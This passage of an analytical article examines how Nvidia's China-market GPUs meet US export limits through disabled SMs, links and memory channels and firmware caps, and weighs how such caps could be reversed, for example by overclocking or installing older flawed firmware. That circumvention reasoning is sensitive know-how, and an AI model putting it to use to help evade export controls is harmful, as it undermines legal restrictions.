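The cut begins to reduce performance when the chip serves more users. Zhang and colleagues tested a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check all the guesses in one pass, which does extra arithmetic to save memory reads. With one request at a time, guessing further ahead raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests, the tensor cores were already busy, and the same change lowered output from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

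The cap's effect also depends on the design of the model. *GQLA* (2026) examines the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory, and the H800, an earlier chip for China that kept most or all of the H100's arithmetic. Some newer attention methods do more calculation on each byte they read, which suits the H800. The same methods reach the tensor limit on the H20-3e and leave part of its memory bandwidth unused. A Chinese developer can reduce the cap's effect by designing models around it, but a model designed for other chips may not run well on the capped one.

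### The RTX 4090 D and its clock

The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China, has a much simpler cap. Its die has 144 SMs, as many as the H100's, though the two chips are different. Nvidia enables 128 of them in the ordinary RTX 4090 and 114 in the D version, about 11% fewer. TechPowerUp reports the same maximum rated clock for both, 2,520 MHz.

Here the missing SMs explain the whole reduction. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) gives the RTX 4090's official peak as 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

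RTX 4090: 660.6 × 8 = 5,285

RTX 4090 D: 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707

The original card was about 10% over the 4,800 limit for gaming cards, and the new one is 2% under it. SMs on this die come in pairs, and the new card could have had one more pair and stayed under the limit, at about 4,790.

The margin is so narrow that raising the clock by 2%, to about 2,570 MHz, would use it up. Companies such as ASUS and MSI build cards around Nvidia's chips and often sell versions with a higher clock set at the factory. Since BIS uses the highest performance the manufacturer claims, one datasheet listing a faster clock could push a card over the limit.

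Early reports said that Nvidia had restricted overclocking, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* noted that the restriction also covered partners' cards. TechPowerUp reports that the Hong Kong site HKEPC soon tested a card and concluded that Nvidia had barred board makers from presetting an overclock, but that users could still overclock the cards themselves. HKEPC's ASUS card matched an unrestricted RTX 4090 after heavy adjustment. Another outlet gained only 3.7% with a Zotac card, but even that would raise the TPP to about 4,880 if the tensor cores sped up by the same amount.

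*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* measured an RTX 4090 running faster than its rated peak, probably because these cards often exceed their rated clock when they have spare power and cooling. An RTX 4090 D may therefore run at a speed equivalent to more than 4,800 TPP without any adjustment by its owner, though its rated TPP is 4,707.

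Jon Peddie Research pointed out that buying about 12% more cards is a cheaper way round the cap. Overclocking is far less of a concern with the H20. A slightly higher clock would take it past 2,400, but would add only a few percent to the speed of a chip with 15% of the H100's tensor performance.

### What a deep cut costs

Engineers call the routine disabling of faulty blocks floorsweeping, and software can detect the result. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) mapped an H100 and found its 132 SMs in groups of unequal size. Programs that need SMs in sets of four or eight from the same group could use only 124 of the 132. The layout also differs between copies of the same product. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) used two copies of the B200, a newer Nvidia accelerator. One had 74 SMs in each half, and the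 other had 70 in one half and 78 in the other.

The uneven layout can also affect speed. According to *Joule is FLOP* (2026), the two dies in a B200 have similar power budgets, so the die with more working SMs has less power per SM and runs at a lower clock.

An H100 can have 12 of its 144 SMs switched off, and an H20 can have 66. Nvidia could therefore use dies that are too faulty for the H100 to make H20s, but there are probably very few of them. At one fault per 10 square centimetres, a plausible rate for a mature process, the average die has about 0.8 faults. Because SMs come in pairs, a die would need faults in at least seven different pairs to be ruled out as an H100 by the SM count alone. If faults fall at random, that happens to roughly one die in 40,000, or one in 700 at twice that fault rate.

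Real faults tend to cluster, and some dies fail as H100s for other reasons, such as drawing too much power. The true share is therefore higher, but it can't be high enough to supply most H20s. Heim mentions projections of a million H20 sales. If one die in 100 were unfit for an H100 but good enough for an H20, Nvidia would need 100 million dies to make a million H20s. Heim puts US companies' output at around 10 million AI chips in 2025, so most H20s must contain dies that could have become H100s.

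The H20 uses all six of the die's memory connections and the full cache, so a die with one faulty memory connection could still become an H100 but not an H20.

The wasted silicon costs little. If a wafer costs $16,000 and holds 60 dies, each die costs about $270 before testing and packaging. The larger cost is the revenue lost when production is limited and Nvidia makes an H20 in place of an H100. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $12,000 to $15,000 for the H20, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. At those prices, Nvidia would give up $10,000 to $18,000 in revenue on each chip. Nvidia had little room to raise the H20's price, because buyers could choose Huawei's Ascend 910B, which sold for about $17,000 and was faster in some respects.

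Production was limited when Nvidia launched the H20. The chip needs CoWoS, TSMC's process for mounting a die and its memory on a shared silicon base, and Patel and colleagues expected the new chips to prolong the CoWoS shortage. Each H20 also uses six stacks of scarce memory instead of five. But if packaging and memory are plentiful, each H20 is an extra sale at many times the cost of its silicon, and the disabled SMs have little effect on Nvidia's finances.

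Because blown fuses are permanent, a vendor that switches off processors on good dies also takes the risk that the Chinese market will close. Nvidia had to write down its H20 stock after the April 2025 letter stopped sales.

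## Cutting chip-to-chip links and memory channels

The H20's links run at the same speed as the H100's because the 2023 performance bands no longer included link bandwidth. In its two earlier data-centre chips for China, the A800 and the H800, Nvidia kept the AI arithmetic speed but cut link bandwidth by between a third and just over half. Since 2025 Nvidia has also cut memory bandwidth on gaming and workstation cards.

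### How link bandwidth adds up

Nvidia calls its chip-to-chip connection NVLink. Each GPU has several links, and each link consists of a few lanes, which are pairs of wires that carry one stream of bits in one direction. The total is a product:

link bandwidth = links × lanes per link each way × bits per second per lane × 2 directions

The H100 has 18 links with two lanes in each direction, and each lane carries 100 gigabits per second, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Counting both directions, the total is 18 × 2 × 100 × 2 = 7,200 gigabits, or 900 gigabytes (GB), per second. The A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, has 12 links with four slower lanes in each direction and reaches 600 GB/s. Each link carries 50 GB/s on both chips. The B200 was the first to double the rate per link, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

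A vendor can cut the total bandwidth of a chip's links by switching off some of the links on the die, running every lane more slowly, or leaving out some of the connections on the circuit board. Any one of these is enough. A link carries no data if the circuits at either end are off or the wires between them are missing.

Nvidia's standard management tool helps distinguish these methods. It reports how many links join each pair of GPUs, and on an ordinary H100 server it shows "NV18", for 18 links, as in NVIDIA's *Validate the system topology/NVlink*. A second report lists the speed of each link. The forum thread *H100 NVL status show 18/17 links* includes one of these reports from the owner of a version of the H100, with 12 links running at 26.6 GB/s in each direction and six blank lines. Fewer links would leave more lines blank, whereas a chip with slower lanes would still list all its links,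 each at a lower speed.

### The A800 has eight links instead of twelve

The A800 went on sale in China in late 2022. According to Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), it differs from the A100 only in its links, which carry 400 GB/s instead of 600. It still performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992. That is above the 4,800 threshold, so the chip avoided the 2022 licence requirement only because its links were slower.

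The best evidence for Nvidia's method comes from a user's blog post, *test GPU server multiGPU performance* (daydreamatnight, 2023), which reports tests of a server with eight A800s in early 2023. The management tool printed "NV8" for every pair of GPUs, meaning that eight links were active. Copies between two GPUs reached about 186 GB/s in one direction and 364 GB/s in both. The one-way speed was 93% of the 200 GB/s theoretical limit for eight links at the A100's normal rate. If Nvidia had slowed the lanes instead of disabling links, the tool would have listed 12 links, or the eight would have run well below 186 GB/s.

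The A800 has the same bandwidth limit on very different boards, which suggests that Nvidia disabled the other four links in the chip or its firmware. Lenovo Press lists 400 GB/s for both the server version and the plug-in card, and Nvidia lists the same figure for a later workstation version. A server board with four switch chips instead of the A100's six would also produce "NV8", because each GPU has two links to each switch. But that wouldn't explain the limit on the plug-in cards, which connect in pairs through small bridges without any switches.

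An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The phrase responds to the 2022 rule, which also covered chips that could be programmed to go faster. If the statement is accurate, customers can't restore the links with software. Nvidia could have prevented this with fuses or with firmware that only it can sign, but it has not said which it used. The spokesperson also said that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, about when the US restrictions arrived, which left no time to design a new die.

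Nvidia cut more links than the 2022 rule required. The rule's limit of 600 GB/s counted all of a chip's connections except those to memory, so it included PCIe, the standard connection between a card and its host computer. With eight links, the A800's total is 400 + 64 = 464 GB/s. Ten links would have brought it to 564 GB/s, still under the limit. Nvidia has not explained the choice, but the layout of the links may be the reason. The forum listing shows the active links in three groups of four, and switching off one such group on an A100 would leave eight.

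### The H800 runs at 400 GB/s, not 300

The H800 followed in 2023 as the Chinese version of the H100. Nvidia would not describe the differences at first. Reuters quoted an industry source who said the link speed was about half that of the H100, and Tom's Hardware concluded from this that it was 300 GB/s, half the 600 GB/s of the A100 and the H100's plug-in card. Half the speed of the H100 module used in large servers, which has 900 GB/s, would be 450 GB/s.

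Later documents give the H800's chip-to-chip bandwidth as 400 GB/s. Lenovo Press (2023) lists that figure for two H800 cards. Engineers at DeepSeek and Ant Group, which both ran the server version, also report it and compare it with the H100's 900 GB/s. Since 400 is 44% of 900, the Reuters source was roughly right, and the mistake was in the arithmetic that followed.

Nvidia probably disabled links on the H800, as it did on the A800, though no published link report confirms this. Eight links at the normal rate give exactly 400 GB/s. Keeping all 18 would have required an unusual rate of about 44 gigabits per second per lane.

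| | Links | Lanes per link each way | Gigabits per second per lane | Total, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12 | 4 | 50 | 600 |
| A800 | 8 | 4 | 50 | 400 |
| H100 | 18 | 2 | 100 | 900 |
| H800 (links and lane rate inferred) | 8 | 2 | 100 | 400 |

Lenovo Press tells buyers of the plug-in H800 to order three bridges for each pair of cards. If each bridge carries four links, as the groups in the forum listing suggest, three bridges have room for 12 links, or 600 GB/s. In that case, something other than the bridges limits the card to 400 GB/s.

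The H800 kept the H100's AI arithmetic. Lenovo Press gives the plug-in card's 8-bit speed as 3,026 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or 1,513 trillion without. The speed without sparsity gives a TPP of about 12,100, five times the H20's. Nvidia reduced double-precision arithmetic to 0.8 trillion operations per second, although the link test did not require this cut.

Lenovo withdrew both products in the last week of October 2023, just after BIS published the new bands that replaced the link test.

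### How engineers worked around slower links

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company designed the model and its training around the hardware.

DeepSeek's most direct change was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits each matrix multiplication across several GPUs, which must combine their partial results in every layer before they can continue. That is practical over fast links, but DeepSeek found it inefficient at 400 GB/s. Instead, it assigned different layers, and different parts of a layer, to different GPUs.

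DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between GPUs, because each token's data has to travel to whichever GPUs hold its experts. DeepSeek kept much of that traffic from delaying computation by using a schedule called DualPipe, in which a GPU processes one batch of data while it exchanges another. It also gave each GPU in its eight-GPU servers its own 400-gigabit-per-second network card.

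Those network cards are part of the reason the cut had a limited effect on performance. Each carries 50 GB/s in one direction, while the H800's reduced links carry 200 GB/s. In a large cluster, most GPUs are in other servers, and traffic to them goes through the slower cards whether the chip is an H800 or an H100. DeepSeek's technical report on the model describes a rule that suits this imbalance. A token may go to experts on at most four servers, and the links then distribute its data within each server.

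Zhao and colleagues also calculate how fast such a model could produce text if communication were the only limit. In their example, each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the tokens to the experts and collecting the results takes about 121 microseconds over the network cards. With two batches taking turns through 61 layers, one token takes 14.76 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs connected by fast links, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. An H100 with full-speed links and the same network cards would also be limited to 67, so for this kind of work the number of GPUs that the links reach matters more than the 500 GB/s that Nvidia removed.

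The cut is more noticeable when one model runs inside a single server. Shen, Zhang and Zhao, three engineers at Ant Group, ran a 32-billion-parameter model on eight H800s with a 64,000-token prompt (*FlexLink*, 2025). Communication took 36% of the time needed to read the prompt. The H100's links are 2.25 times as fast. If communication time depends only on bandwidth, communication on an H100 server would take 16% of the H800 server's total time instead of 36%. The H100 server would then finish in 80% of the time, so the cap makes reading the prompt take about 25% longer.

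Ant Group's FlexLink software recovers part of the lost bandwidth. Inside a server, Nvidia's communication library uses only NVLink and leaves the PCIe connection and network cards idle. FlexLink sends 2% to 22% of the traffic over those slower routes and adjusts the share as it runs so that they don't delay the rest. This raised the bandwidth of common exchange operations by up to 27%. At best, an H800 behaves as if its links carried about 508 GB/s, still far below the H100's 900 GB/s. The method is especially useful for capped chips because the H800's PCIe bandwidth equals 32% of its NVLink bandwidth, compared with 14% for the H100.

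These workarounds leave the cap in place and don't require access to the chip's firmware or fuses, so anyone with good engineers can use them. DeepSeek's experience supports BIS's 2023 view that capped chips were still good for training.

### Memory channels and the RTX 5090 D V2

Memory bandwidth is a similar product:

memory bandwidth = channels × bits per channel × bits per second per wire ÷ 8

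The first two factors together give the width of the memory bus. A data-centre GPU has a very wide bus to its memory stacks. NVIDIA's workstation A800 has 5,120 wires that each carry roughly 2.4 gigabits per second. Gaming cards have far fewer wires and run them much faster.

The RTX 5090 D V2 is a gaming card for China that Nvidia launched in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* gives its specifications beside those of the ordinary RTX 5090. Both use the same die, with 170 SMs enabled and memory that runs at 28 gigabits per second:

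RTX 5090: 16 channels × 32 bits × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s

RTX 5090 D V2: 12 channels × 32 bits × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s

Each memory channel on these cards connects to one 2-gigabyte chip, so cutting channels also reduced capacity, from 32 gigabytes on the RTX 5090 D to 24 on the V2. A model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 30 gigabytes, so it fits on the RTX 5090 D but not on the V2. The RTX 5090 D had kept the full memory but capped arithmetic performance, and the V2 has the same cap.

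Tom's Hardware infers from the specifications that the card must have four empty positions where memory chips would otherwise sit. The inference is reasonable, but the article doesn't include a teardown to confirm it. The specifications don't show whether Nvidia blew fuses for the four channels, disabled them in firmware or left them unconnected.

Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* summarises tests by the Chinese site Expreview, which compared the RTX 5090 D V2 with the RTX 5090 D. The V2 was 1% to 2% slower in games, up to 10% slower with language models, and 10% to 19% slower in three scenes of the rendering program Blender. Khan attributes the losses to the V2's smaller memory capacity. Its lower memory bandwidth seems a likelier cause in most of these tests, because a job that fits into 24 gigabytes doesn't run faster with 32.

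### The RTX Pro cards of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's RTX Pro workstation cards have become another compliant product for Chinese AI companies. The first, the RTX Pro 6000D, had little success. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and sample cards were slower than the RTX 5090, which smugglers sold for less than half that price, according to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). China's internet regulator then told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports.

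The main compliant card in 2026 was the RTX Pro 5500, which appeared in September. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered three million of them for $35 billion, though Nvidia could supply only about a tenth, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could supply at 1%. These figures are for orders rather than deliveries and are hard to reconcile, but both reports describe limited supply as the main constraint. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, also describes compliant cards as running short.

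The RTX PRO 5500 has the same die and 170 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. At the RTX 5090's full tensor speed, that many SMs would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700. To comply with the 4,800 limit, the card would therefore need a cap on its arithmetic speed as well as a memory cut.

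The RTX Pro 5500 probably has 14 memory channels, two fewer than the uncut RTX Pro 6000. It has 84 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, but Nvidia does not give the width of the bus, as Lilly (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*. The card maker PNY lists 416 bits, which Lilly suspects is a misprint for 448. The memory capacity makes 448 more likely, because a 448-bit bus has 14 channels, and 6 gigabytes on each, as on the RTX Pro 6000, gives exactly 84. A 416-bit bus has 13 channels and would need a mixture of memory chips to reach that total.

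Whether the bus is 448 or 416 bits wide, the memory must also run below the RTX 5090's 28 gigabits per second. A 448-bit bus reaches 1,398 GB/s at 25 gigabits per second, and a 416-bit bus at just under 27. So Nvidia seems to have made most of the cut by removing memory channels and the rest by lowering the memory speed. The target was probably 1,400 GB/s. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the US restrictions of that April set a limit there, though no published rule contains it. Reuters also gave the same 1,398 GB/s figure for the RTX Pro 6000D's bandwidth.

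Some ordinary products fall below these limits without a special version. The RTX Pro 5000 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026) lists a 384-bit memory bus, 1,344 GB/s of memory bandwidth and an AI speed that corresponds to a TPP of about 4,100, if Nvidia calculates that speed as it does for gaming cards. It is unclear whether Chinese companies buy this card in large numbers.

The RTX Pro cards also lack NVLink, so they exchange data over PCIe at 128 GB/s, a seventh of the H20's link bandwidth. In daydreamatnight's A800 server, turning off the direct connection cut the transfer speed between two GPUs from 186 GB/s to about 20 GB/s. A data centre of workstation cards is therefore best suited to running many copies of a model that fits on one card.

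### What it would take to undo each cut

A speed setting is the easiest limit to reverse, because the circuits can still run at the higher speed. Owners of gaming cards often raise the memory speed with ordinary tuning software, and an increase of just over 4% would take an RTX 5090 D V2 past 1,400 GB/s. If the driver blocks changes, the setting is only as secure as the firmware that contains it. The possible gain is small, though. At the RTX 5090's memory speed, an RTX Pro 5500 with a 448-bit bus would gain about 12%, reaching 1,568 GB/s.

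Leaving a memory position on a board empty is a weak limit by itself, because a workshop that can replace memory chips can also fill the empty position. It can get around a missing wire by moving the die to a board that has the wire. Both changes work only if the die supports them. If the memory channel for the empty position is turned off on the die, the added chip will go unused.

Restoring a link or memory channel disabled by a fuse is as hard as restoring a fused SM, and the restored part may be faulty. The RTX 5090 needs all 16 memory channels, so a die with one bad channel can't go into that card but could go into a V2. Restoring an SM speeds up its own chip, but restoring the links on only one chip is nearly useless because GPUs that share a job wait for the slowest of them. The owner of an eight-GPU H800 server would have to restore ten links on every chip, 80 in all, and the switches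 and wiring would have to support them.

Workshops sell gaming cards with more memory than Nvidia gave them, such as RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes instead of 24. They attach larger memory chips, or more of them, to channels that Nvidia left enabled, and the firmware has to accept the new amount. The memory bus stays the same width. These modifications show that outsiders can overcome a limit on capacity, but they don't show that anyone can restore a disabled channel. With two 2-gigabyte chips on each of its 12 channels, an RTX 5090 D V2 could hold 48 gigabytes, more than a standard RTX 5090, but its bandwidth would still be 1,344 GB/s.

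## Limits set by firmware and drivers

The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in China in January 2025, has the same die, 170 SMs and 32 gigabytes of memory as the ordinary RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 29% lower. Nvidia has not explained how it lowers the speed, and press reports have mostly assumed that the limit is in firmware or the driver. Such a limit would be easy to add and need not affect games, but it would last only as long as owners could not get the card to run different firmware or drivers.

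### How a chip decides which firmware to run

Nvidia protects its firmware with digital signatures. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a secret private key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone without the private key can copy signed firmware but can't change it and produce a new valid signature.

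The first check has to come from code that no one can replace. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations of the H100 and the RTX 5090, that code is in read-only memory on the die and runs on a small security processor as soon as the card has power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps. The driver on the host computer gives the security processor the location of a first piece of firmware, along with its hash, signature and public key. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and loads a larger program that manages the GPU. Since the driver supplies the public key, there must also be a way to check on the chip that the key is Nvidia's. Chip designers usually store a hash of the trusted key in read-only memory or fuses.

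GPUs of the A100's generation use several small controllers, called Falcons, for start-up, security and power management. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes levels of trust for the code they run. Code at the highest level can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature. According to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the same documentation, one such program sets aside a protected area of memory for data used in power management, and only code at the highest level can access it afterwards. So even an owner with full control of the host computer can't rewrite that data.

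Signed firmware sets the maximum speed or power, and the driver can select a lower value but not a higher one, so the limit can remain in force even on a machine the vendor doesn't own. The same barrier affects Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, which can't control the fan speed on some Maxwell-generation cards without high-security firmware.

The signatures are very hard to forge. In a message to other kernel developers, Tabi (2026) lists their lengths for several dies. The H100's are 384 bytes, which matches the 3,072-bit RSA scheme in the documentation. Those for the RTX 5090's die are 96 bytes, with a 97-byte key, which fits a 384-bit elliptic-curve scheme. Cryptographers consider the elliptic-curve scheme stronger against ordinary computers, despite its shorter signatures. An attacker would do better to look for a mistake in the code that checks the signatures, or for genuine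 Nvidia software that lacks the limit.

Some settings can be changed without new firmware. The security processor on Hopper and Blackwell chips accepts commands that read or change what Nvidia calls "knobs", which include error correction and the configuration of the chip-to-chip links. Each knob has a current value and a stored value that applies at the next start. If a performance cap were stored this way, anyone allowed to change the knob could remove the cap, and the documentation does not specify who is allowed to. There is no evidence that Nvidia caps its export chips this way.

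### Keeping old firmware out

A signature proves that firmware came from Nvidia, but it stays valid even after Nvidia finds a flaw in that firmware. An owner could therefore install an old, flawed version and use the flaw to bypass a limit. Vendors prevent this with anti-rollback fuses, which record the oldest version a chip will accept.

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of its guide for developers of car computers, explains the company's scheme for those chips. The signed part of each program contains a version number, and the chip's fuses hold another:

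program's number ≥ number in the fuses → the program may start

If the fuses hold the number 3, version 2 fails the check even though its signature is genuine, but versions 3 and 4 run. The number rises only when Nvidia decides that older versions are no longer safe, so it is separate from the version number that customers see.

Nvidia burns one set of fuses into these chips on its production line. The product's manufacturer can raise the value of a second set after the sale, and the chip adds the two values together. Nvidia's set stores an ordinary binary number, while the second set works as a tally, with one more fuse burnt for each step. A tally suits updates in the field because a burnt fuse can't be restored. In binary, going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would require clearing a bit that is already burnt.

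The loader compares the numbers before loading some programs. The firmware for Falcon controllers checks itself instead, which protects the chip only if the old firmware contains a working check. The guide lists a loader check for this firmware as still to be determined.

Nvidia's GPUs have similar fuses. In the Linux kernel's open driver for these GPUs, *fwsec.rs* reads a version number from the fuses and looks for a matching signature in the firmware. If there is none, the driver does not continue. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after version 1.8.0 has been installed on Hopper servers that use confidential computing, but it doesn't specify whether a fuse prevents this.

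Anti-rollback is much less effective on cards that are already in use. Nvidia can set a higher minimum firmware version on every chip it has yet to ship, but on a sold chip the minimum rises only if the owner installs an update that burns the fuse. An owner who wants to keep an old flaw can refuse the update. That owner may eventually need a newer driver to run new software, but a data centre that runs the same few models can wait a long time.

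### Fixed rates and forbidden work

Firmware can limit a card at all times or only during certain kinds of work. The simpler design is a fixed rate limit, which might cap the clock speed or let the tensor cores start an operation in only some cycles. Because the limit applies to every program, users can't avoid it by changing their programs. It fails if someone changes the setting, replaces the code that applies it, or raises another factor that determines speed, such as the clock speed when only the tensor cores are limited.

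The other design slows the card when it detects a forbidden task. This suits a vendor that wants to spare most customers from the limit, but it can fail even when every signature check works. A programmer can rewrite the task so that it no longer matches the pattern the limiter uses, or mix it with permitted work. If the vendor broadens the pattern to catch these tricks, the limiter starts to slow legitimate programs.

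AI workloads would be especially hard to limit on a gaming card. Modern games run neural networks on the tensor cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The limiter would have to distinguish these networks from any others, even though both consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

Slowing a card only when it detects a language model may also not satisfy BIS, because the formula for total processing performance (TPP) uses the chip's theoretical peak. The card can still multiply matrices at full speed before the detection, so its peak is unchanged. To lower TPP, Nvidia needs a limit that applies to tensor arithmetic in general.

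### The RTX 5090 D

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the ordinary card's advertised AI speed is 3,352 trillion operations per second (TOPS), and the Chinese card's is 2,375. Both figures are for 4-bit numbers and assume sparsity, which doubles them. Since the US rule gives no credit for sparsity, the TPP is half the advertised speed times four:

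RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090 D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The resulting TPP is 4,750, just under the 4,800 limit for gaming cards. Nvidia can't have slowed only the 4-bit arithmetic, because the rule uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. If the RTX 5090 keeps the usual ratio between bit length and speed, its 8-bit and 16-bit modes also have a TPP of about 6,700, so the cap must cover all three.

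Nvidia more likely chose a performance target for the Chinese card and set a rate to match than disabled some of its tensor cores. The ordinary card has 170 SMs and a rated clock of 2,407 MHz, so its speed works out at 4,096 4-bit operations per SM per cycle, an exact power of two. The Chinese card's works out at about 2,902, or 71% of that, which is an odd fraction to get by disabling hardware. Each SM has four tensor cores. Disabling one in every SM would leave a TPP of 5,028, still too high, and disabling two would leave only 3,352. Disabling all the tensor cores in 50 of the SMs would give 4,732, but the published TPP is 4,750, a round number just under the limit.

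HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* reports that a leaker on the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell also claimed before the launch that the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D have identical hardware, with no tensor cores disabled. Nvidia made the previous card of this kind, the RTX 4090 D, by disabling SMs.

If the limit is a rate that has to hold for every program, it is most plausibly set in the signed firmware or the chip's fuses. The Linux driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system, is an unlikely place because Nvidia requires the open-source version for Blackwell cards, and anyone can read and edit it. A limit in Nvidia's closed maths libraries would affect only programs that use them, and programmers can write their own matrix routines.

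The cap may well involve both a fuse and firmware. Something in the card must identify it as a 5090 D, and a fuse is the obvious place to record this. Firmware could read the model from the fuse and apply the lower rate. An owner then couldn't remove the cap by changing an identification number, as owners of the Radeon 9500 once did, but a flaw in the firmware could still defeat it. This is a guess, as there is no public evidence for or against a fuse.

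If Nvidia capped the number of operations per cycle, the card would still exceed the export threshold of 4,800 at a clock speed of about 2,430 MHz, and gaming cards often run faster than their rated speed. A cap on total operations per second would avoid this but be more complicated to build.

### What a forum post claimed

Much of what people believe about the RTX 5090 D comes from one Chiphell post that appeared before the card went on sale. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* lists the post's main claims: the card locks its performance after three seconds of certain kinds of work, its power limit is fixed, and it will not work with other GPUs.

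Reports in English relied on machine translations of the post and disagreed about its meaning. Tom's Hardware took the lock to cover cryptocurrency mining and running AI models, but apparently not generative AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* names the author as "Omonob" and describes the lock as a cut in power that also applies to attempts to use several GPUs. The translation in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance* mentions "alchemy", which is Chinese slang for training neural networks. The post's author also admitted not knowing whether the ordinary RTX 5090 behaved the same way, so the post is weak evidence for a special lock on the Chinese card.

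Tony Yu, the general manager of Asus China, ran an RTX 5090 D at 3.4 gigahertz and 1,000 watts, well above its rated 575 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*. Yu used liquid nitrogen and modified the circuit board, so an ordinary owner may still face a fixed power limit, but nothing in the chip makes overclocking impossible. If the card's performance cap is a fixed number of operations per cycle, its TPP at that clock was about 6,700, as much as an ordinary RTX 5090 at its rated speed. Yu published results only for graphics tests, which don't show whether the tensor cores sped up.

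The cap does not affect rendering. RenderJuice's *RTX 5090 vs RTX 5090 D for Blender* gives benchmark scores of 15,017 for the RTX 5090 and 14,931 for the RTX 5090 D, a gap of 0.6%. This supports the idea that the cap does not limit the ordinary cores, but rendering tests are weak evidence about matrix multiplication.

Careful measurements of the two cards' AI speed are hard to find. A post on the Japanese programming site Zenn discusses a report of unexpectedly slow matrix multiplication on an RTX 5090 D, but the export cap does not appear to be the cause. Owners of the ordinary RTX 5090 then reported the same problem, and the investigators suspected Nvidia's maths library or the way the AI software called it.

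The AI tests of the RTX 5090 D V2 also cast doubt on the three-second lock. Wccftech reports a 10% gap between the two cards, and a lock that crippled both within seconds would probably have hidden much of it. A narrower lock on particular programs is still possible.

### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Nvidia had already tried to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. In early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't find them in shops. The miners used them to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, by performing huge numbers of calculations called hashes. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. It also launched a separate line of cards for miners. Nvidia later extended the limiter, known as Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to most of its other gaming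 cards.

Nvidia was confident that the limit would hold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company as saying that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, often called its BIOS. Each would work only with genuine Nvidia software.

Within a month of the launch, Nvidia released a driver that lacked part of the limiter. Driver 470.05 went out to developers and Windows testers with code meant for internal use, which let some cards mine at full speed (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The handshake didn't prevent this, because the driver had a genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Smith put the profit from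 an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, so a card bought at its official price of $329 could pay for itself in a little over two months.

The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows and large mining operations mostly used Linux. Other checks also still worked. The limiter checked for cards with neither a monitor nor a fast connection to the host computer, since mining needs neither. These checks detect how a card is used rather than which algorithm it runs, so someone who isn't mining could also trigger them.

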